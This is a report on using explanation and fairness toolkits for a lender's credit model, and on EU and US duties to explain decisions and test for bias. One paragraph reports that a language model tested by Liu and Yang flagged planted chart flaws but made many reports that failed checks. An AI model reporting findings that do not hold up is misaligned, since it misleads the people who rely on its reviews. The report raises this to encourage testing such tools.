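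Default settings need a different kind of check because they can influence people's judgement even when the software works correctly. A developer who reads only Fairlearn's single figure for the gap, and not its results for each group, won't know which group is worse off. One who looks only at SHAP's bar chart can miss a large effect on a few people. In the 2024 experiment, many participants chose whatever looked most obvious, so the chart a package displays first may determine what its users conclude. The lender can reduce this risk by writing down, before anyone opens the package, which groups and errors matter and how large a gap would require action.

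A toolkit should also use the same scale on all charts of the same kind. Kaur and colleagues noticed in 2020 that many participants overlooked differences in scale between charts and misjudged how much each feature contributed. If the software stretches every chart to fill the screen, an attribution of −0.02 for one applicant can look as large as −0.20 for another.

Using the packages also requires expertise that a small lender may not have. RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's AI research lab, found in an undated review that toolkits for reducing bias require some prior knowledge of fairness, while those that teach the subject lack options for doing so. A newcomer who starts with a teaching tool would therefore have to switch packages to reduce a model's bias.

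Before relying on its staff to review the charts, the lender can test them as the researchers did. A developer takes a copy of the loan records, replaces the income of 10% of the reliable borrowers with the average income, and trains a model on the result. The income curve should then have a spike at the average. If the reviewers don't ask about the spike, a package with more charts is unlikely to help them.

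Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, could install the toolkits and plot the charts for the lender. That should reduce some of the difficulties Lee and Singh described, but it would also make charts even easier to get, and the people in the 2024 experiment who got theirs without effort gave worse answers. The lender can't simply rely on a language model to read the charts either. The one Liu and Yang tested found nearly all the planted flaws, but most of its reports that could be checked failed. The lender could test an agent on the same altered loan records it gives its staff, and on an unaltered copy to see how many flaws the agent reports that aren't there.

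## Explanation and bias duties in European law

Two European laws can give a refused applicant the right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that a computer makes alone using personal data. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also covers decisions in which a person takes part, and adds duties toward regulators and users. It applies to AI systems that companies sell or use in the European Union, wherever the companies are based. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including credit scoring.

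The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops or markets a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring model from a software company is usually only a deployer. The lender trained its own model and uses it, so it is both.

| Provision | Who must act | For whom | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Provider | People the system affects | Examine the data for bias, and prevent and correct it |
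| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Regulators | Document the system's design, logic and performance |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployers | Make the output interpretable and supply instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Staff who oversee the system | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
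| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever controls the use of the data | The person affected | Give meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |

### Documentation, oversight and bias checks

The technical documentation under Article 11 describes the model as a whole. Regulators use it to check whether the system complies with the Act, so it has to cover details including what the model is optimized for, how much its main inputs count and how accurate it is for particular groups. The lender could take much of this from an EBM's curves or a SHAP summary, together with group metrics from Fairlearn, but would have to write the rest, including the reasons for its design choices.

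Article 13 requires that the people who use the system receive instructions that state its purpose and limits and help them interpret its output. Under Article 14, the staff who oversee the system must be able to interpret that output correctly, using any available interpretation tools, and to override it. A SHAP chart on a loan officer's screen is therefore relevant evidence, but it doesn't show that the officer can interpret the chart. Kaur and colleagues found that few practitioners could accurately explain the scores on such a chart. Testing the officers on a few cases with known answers would give the lender better evidence.

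Article 10 requires the lender to look for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The Act specifies no fairness metric or maximum gap, so the lender's difference of 0.10 in true positive rates does not by itself establish compliance or a breach. Whether the difference is unlawful depends mainly on separate anti-discrimination laws, under which a neutral practice that disadvantages an ethnic group needs an objective justification. The lender's test of retraining the model without postcode would help show whether using postcode can be justified.

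Article 10 also covers the data itself. The toolkits are less help here, because group metrics can't detect biased repayment records.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

To compare ethnic groups, the lender needs to know who belongs to which. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The original AI Act made an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this exception with a new Article 4a. The new article also allows deployers and the providers of other AI systems to use such data for bias testing, but expressly creates no duty for them to test.

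Under Article 4a, the lender may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. It must pseudonymize the data, limit its reuse and control who sees it. It must not give other parties access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data.

The lender has a good argument that it needs the real group memberships, because guessing them from postcodes can make a gap look much smaller or larger than it is.

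The other conditions restrict what the lender can do with the toolkits. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties prevents an outside auditor from seeing the file. The auditor could still write an Aequitas script for the lender to run and receive only the resulting rates, but would have to trust that the lender used the right file.

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer is difficult to use if group data must be deleted, because it needs each new applicant's group for as long as the lender uses the tool. Reweighing and ExponentiatedGradient fit the rule better because they need group memberships only during training, but the lender would still have to collect the data again to check the following year whether the gap had returned.

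### Two court rulings on automated credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

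Companies could once argue that splitting a decision between two firms exempted it from these rules. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay and passes it to banks. When a woman asked for information about her score, SCHUFA said that its contractual partners made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) rejected this argument and ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

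The ruling concerned two companies, but its reasoning probably extends to a single company whose employees approve whatever the model recommends. If the lender's loan officers review 300 refusals and reverse one, a court may well consider the refusals automated. If they reverse 60, the lender has a much better argument that people made the decisions. The court gave no figure for "strongly", so the lender can't know exactly how many reversals would be enough.

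A later case dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had found the opposite.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the applicant had a "genuine right to an explanation" of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" effectively makes faithfulness part of the legal standard. A lender that uses LIME therefore takes a risk if it hasn't checked how closely LIME's simple model follows the real one.

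An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the firm to disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores the firm had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Apart from that list, these items nearly describe an EBM, whose lookup tables contain such intervals and values.

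The CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. An exact explanation can therefore fail the legal test, as it would if a lender sent an applicant all 702 terms of its EBM.

The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This more useful kind of answer is close to a counterfactual explanation, which packages such as DiCE and Alibi can compute. The wording is a suggestion, though, and a counterfactual alone may leave out data that the model used.

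The court also limited companies' use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold an explanation. A company that considers part of the explanation secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This partly answers Bordt and colleagues' point that applicants can't check an explanation the lender has chosen, because an authority may be able to check it, although the applicant still has to rely on that authority.

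### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. It applies when a decision is based on the output of nearly any system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated.

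Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right. According to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), this means that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR's right to an explanation does. On this reading, the applicant would use the GDPR if the lender's computer refuses everyone below 0.70. She would use Article 86 if a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and makes a real choice.

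The applicant usually can't tell which of these happened until she has the explanation, so it makes sense for the lender to write one letter that satisfies both laws. BEUC wants official guidelines to prevent contradictory answers, and argues that the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case should also apply to Article 86. This is plausible because both provisions require something "meaningful", but the GDPR refers to the logic of an automated decision, whereas Article 86 also covers the system's role in a wider procedure.

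The timetable is less clear than the duty. The Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4a, sensitive data for bias testing | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 86, explanation of a decision | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 10, 11, 13 and 14 for Annex III systems, including credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
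| The same articles for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 keeps the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 because the European Union postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The European Commission marks no change to it in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which reproduces the amended law. The law-firm note *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the general date still holds for provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone.

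A lender could still dispute a request received before December 2027 on the grounds that Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems, while Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. This argument is not very strong. Article 86 identifies the systems by referring to Annex III, and the lawmakers could have postponed that article by name. Their reason for the delay, the lack of standards, also has little to do with telling an applicant why a lender refused her.

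The lender has a stronger argument in Article 111(2), which exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service before Chapter III's starting date unless the design changes significantly from that date on. For credit scoring, that date is presumably 2 December 2027. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 86, and could protect the lender's current model for years. Replacing an EBM with boosted trees would probably end the exemption, but it is unclear whether retraining the same kind of model on new loans would.

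Article 86 of the AI Act still takes effect on its original date, but an applicant may have trouble enforcing the article when a decision relied on an older system. The GDPR has no exemption for older systems, and after the SCHUFA ruling it covers many decisions in which an employee only confirms a score.

### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to determine which explanation methods suit which duties. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and the number of features in an explanation. A legal expert on the team read the Act to decide which properties each provision requires. The score of a method is the average over three clusters, faithfulness, robustness and complexity, leaving out any cluster that the provision does not require. Within each cluster,

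cluster score = Σ λₛ × (ratingₛ / 5) / Σ λₛ

where λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partly required one. For Article 86, SHAP's score works out as follows:

| Cluster | Properties that count | SHAP's ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Includes no irrelevant features; omits no relevant ones | 5 and 5 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Stability; resistance to manipulation (half weight) | 4 and 4 | 0.80 |
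| Complexity | Few features | 3 | 0.60 |
| Average | | | 0.80 |

Before scoring, they removed methods of the wrong kind. Partial dependence describes the whole model, so it can't explain one person's refusal under Article 86. LIME, Anchors and DiCE explain single cases, so they don't qualify for the general documentation under Article 11. SHAP came first for all three sets of provisions:

| Provisions | First | Second | Third |
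|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence, 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to guide the extraction of if-then rules. Its third place for Article 86 is a tie, because DiCE and the contrastive method CEM also score 0.67 by the same formula. Four methods are therefore within about 0.01 of each other.

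Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction to test the ranking, and the order stayed the same. They did not vary the ratings, although these are judgements and matter more than the legal weights. Létoffé and colleagues showed that SHAP can give an importance of 0 to the feature that guarantees a score, so its top marks for faithfulness are the most disputable.

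If SHAP received 3 instead of 5 for both faithfulness properties, its score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, just below Anchors. For Article 11, a cut to 4 would lower its score to 0.71 and put it second to RuleSHAP. The ranking is therefore a reasonable summary of the researchers' opinions, but a lender shouldn't use it as evidence that SHAP meets the law. The researchers also warn that the scores don't prove compliance.

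The formula also undervalues counterfactuals, which the CJEU's press release appears to support. It gives DiCE a lower score because DiCE's suggestions can change from run to run. That would be a serious fault if the lender used DiCE to give the main reason for a refusal. It matters less if the lender only wants to tell the applicant one change that would have led to approval, since the lender can check that by running the model.

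The comparison also leaves out models that need no separate explainer, so a lender that read only the ranking could miss the simplest way to meet the duty. If the lender used a short rule list as its model, the list should get 5 for both faithfulness properties and for having few features. Even if its robustness ratings only matched SHAP's, it would score (1 + 0.8 + 1) / 3 = 0.93 for Article 86.

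### What a toolkit's claim of compliance can mean

Some developers relate their packages to the Act. The Python package calibrated_explanations, which adds uncertainty ranges to predictions and feature weights, comes with a mapping of its functions to the Act's requirements. These ranges could help with oversight under Article 14. For example, a lender might set a threshold of 0.70. If an applicant's score is 0.55 with a range of 0.48 to 0.61, the whole range is below the threshold. If another applicant's score is 0.67 with a range of 0.60 to 0.75, the range includes the threshold, so the loan officer has a good reason to look more closely.

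But the mapping can only identify evidence the package might contribute. The duties belong to the provider and the deployer, and installing the package does not show that an officer looked at the range or had the authority to act on it.

The lender also can't expect much help from toolkit developers. Under Article 25, a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical assistance that the provider needs. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the maintainers of SHAP or Fairlearn don't have to make such an agreement with the lender. Seldon might not qualify for the exemption if the lender builds the current version of Alibi into its system, because that version no longer has an open-source licence.

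### A draft explanation for the refused applicant

Suppose the lender uses boosted trees, and a loan officer reviews every application with a score below 0.70 and may approve it anyway. The applicant with an income of 30,000 and a score of 0.55 asks for an explanation. The lender could answer with the sentences on the left:

| Text of the explanation | Where the lender gets it |
|---|---|
| "A computer model estimated how likely you were to repay. It used your yearly income, the length of your credit history and your postcode." | The lender's own documentation |
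| "Its estimate was 55%. We normally lend at 70% or above." | The model for the estimate; **no package** for the lending policy |
| "Compared with our average applicant, your income lowered the estimate by 10 percentage points, your postcode by 6 and your credit history by 4." | SHAP, with all 1,000 applicants as background data |
| "With an income of 41,000 and no other changes, the estimate would have been 71%. A future application may have a different result." | DiCE for the first sentence; **no package** for the second |
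| "A loan officer compared your stated income with your bank statements. She had the authority to approve the loan despite the estimate." | **No package**; the officer's notes and job description |
| "We refused the loan because the estimate was below 70% and the officer found no other evidence that you could afford the repayments." | **No package**; the record of the decision |
| "You can ask us to correct your data or review the decision, and you can complain to the supervisory authority." | **No package**; the lender's complaints procedure |

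The toolkits supply the two sentences about the effect of her data. Those sentences don't cover the model's role in the procedure, what the officer did or why the lender refused, all of which Article 86 specifically mentions. No explanation method can reconstruct the officer's reasons from the score if the officer kept no notes.

The lender must also not include the sentence about the officer's review in every letter by default. If she only clicked "confirm", the letter would be false, and the refusal would probably count as automated under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case. To write the sentence honestly, the lender needs a procedure that requires the officer to record what she checked and whether she considered approving the loan.

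Leaving out the postcode would be risky for the lender because it is part of the procedure "actually applied". The lender may still be tempted to omit it, since disclosing it could prompt a discrimination complaint. The applicant needs to know that the model uses the postcode to suspect that it disadvantages people in the eastern postcodes, most of whom belong to group B.

The letter would not include the two groups' selection rates, and Article 86 does not clearly entitle her to them. But she can complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the AI Act. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain the system's documentation through that authority when they need it for their work. If the lender has included its group metrics in the documentation, these public bodies can compare the two groups' rates.

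## Explanation and bias duties in United States law

The United States has no single equivalent of the AI Act. Lenders must follow a federal credit law from the 1970s and state anti-discrimination laws. From January 2027, they may also have to follow new rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California. Federal agencies still require lenders to explain why they refuse credit, but have stopped enforcing one of the two main kinds of discrimination claim.

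### The adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. It can't just write that her score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards.

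Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repayment. An unfaithful explanation can therefore put a lender in breach, as it can in Europe.

In other ways, the notice requirement is much weaker than European law. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The notice to the refused applicant with the score of 0.55 might list only "income, place of residence, length of credit history". She would not learn how much each factor mattered or what income would have been enough.

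If her score had fallen into a grey band and a loan officer had then refused her, the reasons would have to come from both the model and the officer's assessment. SHAP can help only with the model's reasons.

### Turning attributions into reasons

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for selecting the reasons. The commentary accepts two methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the passing score.

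This wording suits an EBM, which assigns points to each feature. If the EBM has no pair terms, the difference between the applicant's points for a feature and the group's average equals that feature's interventional Shapley value, with the group as the background data. Boosted trees don't assign separate points to each feature, so the lender can't run the official method on them to check that SHAP gives similar results. The lender can only argue that SHAP extends the same calculation.

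The choice of baseline can change the main reason. Suppose that people who only just qualify earn little more than the refused applicant but have much longer credit histories:

| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with people who just qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the group | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Income | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Postcode | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Credit history | −0.04 | −0.07 |
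| Total | −0.20 | −0.17 |

The main reason for her denial is income in the first column and credit history in the second, and the commentary accepts both baselines. The second baseline seems more useful to her, because it describes what separated her from people who got a loan. The lender can list all the features when there are three, but when there are several hundred, the baseline affects which ones she hears about.

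Grouping matters just as much. Suppose another applicant wants a credit card, and the model uses seven features from her credit report:

| Feature | Attribution | Reason after grouping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances relative to card limits | −0.050 | Card balances | −0.050 |
| Recent credit inquiries | −0.045 | Inquiries | −0.045 |
| Length of credit history | −0.040 | Limited credit record | −0.075 |
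| Number of accounts | −0.035 | Limited credit record | |
| Payments 30 days late | −0.030 | Late payments | −0.080 |
| Payments 60 days late | −0.030 | Late payments | |
| Payments 90 days late | −0.020 | Late payments | |

If the lender reports the top four features, the notice omits late payments, but if it groups the features first, late payments are the main reason. The group totals are sums of individual feature attributions. SHAP's CoalitionExplainer, which adds a whole group at once, could give somewhat different totals.

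Correlated features also need to be grouped, as with the lender that stored pay twice. But a lender could abuse grouping by combining income and postcode, which are also correlated, under "financial circumstances" to keep the postcode out of the letter. That would probably breach the rule against leaving out a principal factor, but the applicant would be unable to detect it.

### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

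*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanation tools can find the reasons. Researchers at Stanford and FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology, conducted the study jointly.

The study used records from one of the three national credit bureaus on about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012, with roughly half for training and half for testing. The models predicted serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a written-off card debt within two years. In the test data, 15% of people with a known outcome defaulted.

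The researchers built a logistic regression, a small neural network, an XGBoost model and a large neural network. The last two used all 652 features. Seven companies then applied their own tools to these models, and the researchers added LIME, SHAP and permutation importance.

The study had no true explanations to check against, so it compared each tool with simple alternatives. One test took the features that a tool identified for a refused applicant and looked for other people with similar values. If the features matter, the model should usually refuse those people too. Another test improved the identified features and measured how far the predicted risk fell, then did the same with randomly chosen features and with features closely correlated with the identified ones.

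Some tools passed both tests, even on the complex models, while others did no better than randomly chosen features. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for the complex models, so the choice of tool matters more for a lender that moves from logistic regression to boosted trees. The report doesn't identify which company produced which result, so a lender can't use it to choose a supplier. But a lender can run the same tests itself, because they need only the model and a set of applicants.

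The more faithful tools also largely agreed once the researchers allowed for correlated features. For example, one tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another might list payments 60 days late, but both belong under "mortgage delinquency". This result is more encouraging than Krishna and colleagues' findings on disagreement, and it supports grouping features before choosing reasons.

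The tools were less useful for giving advice. Even with the best tools, improving only a few features was unlikely to turn a refusal into an approval within a year. Changing broader groups of related features was a more plausible way to gain approval.

Blattner and colleagues did not evaluate the notice itself. The credit bureau required them to hide the names of some features from the companies, so they could not test how well tools translate features into reasons that an applicant would understand.

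### The withdrawn CFPB circulars

Lenders once had more guidance on complex models. In a press release about Circular 2022-03, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. In a footnote to the circular, the agency reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of any approximate explanations they used. In Circular 2023-03, later published in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist that were inaccurate or not specific enough.

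Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" and planned to keep reviewing the documents, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

The duty has not changed, because it comes from the statute and the regulation, and neither has an exception for models that are hard to explain. However, lenders no longer have the agency's explicit warning about approximate explainers, and they may face less pressure to check these tools.

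### Disparate impact after July 2026

Federal law on bias has changed much more. Disparate treatment is deliberately treating people differently because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact requires no intent. Under the old commentary to Regulation B, a lender's neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

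The lender's selection-rate ratio of 0.67 for its riskier loan could have prompted such a claim. If retraining the model without postcode then narrowed the gap without reducing accuracy, that would have been strong evidence against keeping postcode.

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB removed this test from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026 (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). Under the new rule, a neutral factor breaches the regulation only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people with a protected characteristic. The lender's gap alone no longer counts. Its retraining result might still help a plaintiff argue that the lender kept postcode because of whom it excluded, but that is much harder to prove.

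The CFPB mainly argues that ECOA's wording does not provide for disparate-impact claims, and that bringing the regulation into line with the statute matters more than lenders' and borrowers' reliance on the old reading. It also notes that the Supreme Court has not held that every anti-discrimination law allows such claims, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. Supporters also raise a practical objection, with Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) criticizing the agency's earlier search for unintended bias as "untethered to demonstrable causation". This criticism has some merit, since a gap in selection rates does not show what caused it, but the old test also covered business need and alternatives.

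Opponents dispute this reading of the statute. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that the regulation had recognized the test since 1977. Reports from both houses of Congress had endorsed it, and Congress had since amended ECOA several times without rejecting it. ECOA also bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under an employment law with similar wording. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most opposing its proposal, and adopted it as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

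On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. As Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, they also object to the rule's changes on discouraging applicants and on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center is one of the organizations representing them. The National Fair Housing Alliance had already brought a separate case in Washington. The Alliance argues, among other things, that the CFPB did not adequately analyse the costs and benefits and allowed only 32 days for comments.

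Even if the plaintiffs win, federal enforcement may not return soon. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

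### Why lenders may still test

A mortgage lender still has a reason under federal law to compare groups, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Act also covers loans secured by a home or used for home improvements.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, whether lending decisions with a disparate impact are unlawful depends on the state. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong anti-discrimination laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. California's legislature passed a bill to increase enforcement in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

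These laws mostly make a lender liable for an unjustified effect rather than require it to run a particular test. Testing is therefore a sensible precaution for any lender that operates in several states. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* likewise advises creditors not to abandon disparate-impact analysis.

A US lender usually has to guess who belongs to which group, because Regulation B generally forbids it to ask about race outside mortgage lending. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which FinRegLab's study also used. It combines surname and address:

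P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose people with a certain surname are split evenly between groups A and B. Three-quarters of group B and a tenth of group A live in the east. For an eastern applicant with that surname, multiplying the surname and location shares gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for B and 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for A, so the probability of B is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.05), or 88%. For a western applicant with the same surname, it is 22%. This estimate, like a guess based on postcode alone, can misstate the gap if the model also uses postcode.

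If the lender finds a gap, removing the features that seem responsible may not close it. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a paper from the FinRegLab project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested the companies' proposals for fairer models. Dropping the features blamed for disparities did little to improve fairness, presumably because other features carried the same information, and it made the predictions significantly worse.

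Automated searches did better. One method trained models to minimize a weighted sum of prediction error and disparity, then varied the weight to produce a range of models. Another tried many combinations of features and settings without using group membership, and a separate compliance team then compared the resulting models by group. The second approach may appeal to lenders worried about disparate-treatment claims. Fairlearn's ExponentiatedGradient is closer to the first because it uses group membership in training.

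### Bias audits for hiring in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace a person's decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, including a comparison between groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

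The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the overall median.

Suppose the lender scores 350 job applicants and interviews the 35 with the highest scores:

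| | Men (200) | Women (150) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 104 (52%) | 71 (47%) | 0.91 |
| Interviewed | 28 (14%) | 7 (5%) | 0.33 |

The audit of a scoring tool would report a ratio of 0.91, even though men are three times as likely as women to get an interview. Fairlearn or Aequitas could compute both figures in seconds, but the legal formula requires only the first. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

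For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether each of the other employers was breaking the law, did not use such a tool, or had decided that its tool fell outside the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in employment cases, but employers with worse results had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

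The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, also points to weak supervision. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls did not reach the right department.

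### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that required annual impact assessments and reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed it twice. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to challenge it, and the Justice Department intervened. On 14 May 2026, SB 26-189 repealed and replaced the law before it took effect, as described in LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

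The new Colorado law applies from 1 January 2027, the same day as California's regulations on automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two in *A view from DC*:

| | Colorado | California | What a toolkit can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Output makes, guides or assists a decision and affects its outcome | Output replaces human decision-making | Nothing, because this depends on the lender's procedure |
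| Before use | A short notice, which can be public | A notice covering the data, the output, its use and the alternative process | A list of the model's features |
| After the decision | The system's role, in plain language, if the outcome is adverse | On request, how the system processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it | Attributions or EBM points for the processing, but not the system's role |
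| Wrong data | Instructions for correcting facts, but not scores | A general right to correction in the privacy law | A new score from the corrected data |
| Human review | By a trained person who can override the result | An opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions | Charts for the reviewer |

California's rules and Colorado's law differ most in how they treat human involvement. Suppose a loan officer reviews every refusal, understands the score, weighs the other evidence and can change the decision. California's rules then don't apply, but Colorado's law does if the score still influences the outcome. The reviewer in California must know how to interpret the output, as under the EU's AI Act.

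California's rules also matter less to consumer lenders than they appear to in the table, because the state's privacy law exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. The exempt data probably includes most consumer loan applications. California's law would still cover a lender's job applicants if the lender's business is large enough, while Colorado's law has no minimum size.

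Colorado's rulemaking was still unfinished in late October 2026. The state's Department of Law published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The draft presumes that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the score and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), submitted for the hearing by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a decision-maker can reach the same conclusion independently.

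The draft lets a business rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision. If officers confirm 240 of the lender's 300 low-score refusals, the presumption would cover all 240. To rebut it, the lender would need notes showing what the officers checked in each case.

The draft also requires businesses to disclose the final score on request and to name their data sources, including data brokers. The Chamber fears people could use the scores to work out how a model operates, and that businesses can't always trace a supplier's sources. It asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. The Department has offered only to initially focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

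A lender in Colorado can't reuse its federal notice unchanged. Listing "income, place of residence, length of credit history" as the reasons may satisfy Regulation B, but it doesn't describe the model's role in the decision. The lender could add the sentences from its European letter about the model's estimate and the loan officer's review. If the applicant then shows that her income is 41,000 instead of 30,000, an employee can correct the record and run the model once more, without needing an explanation method.
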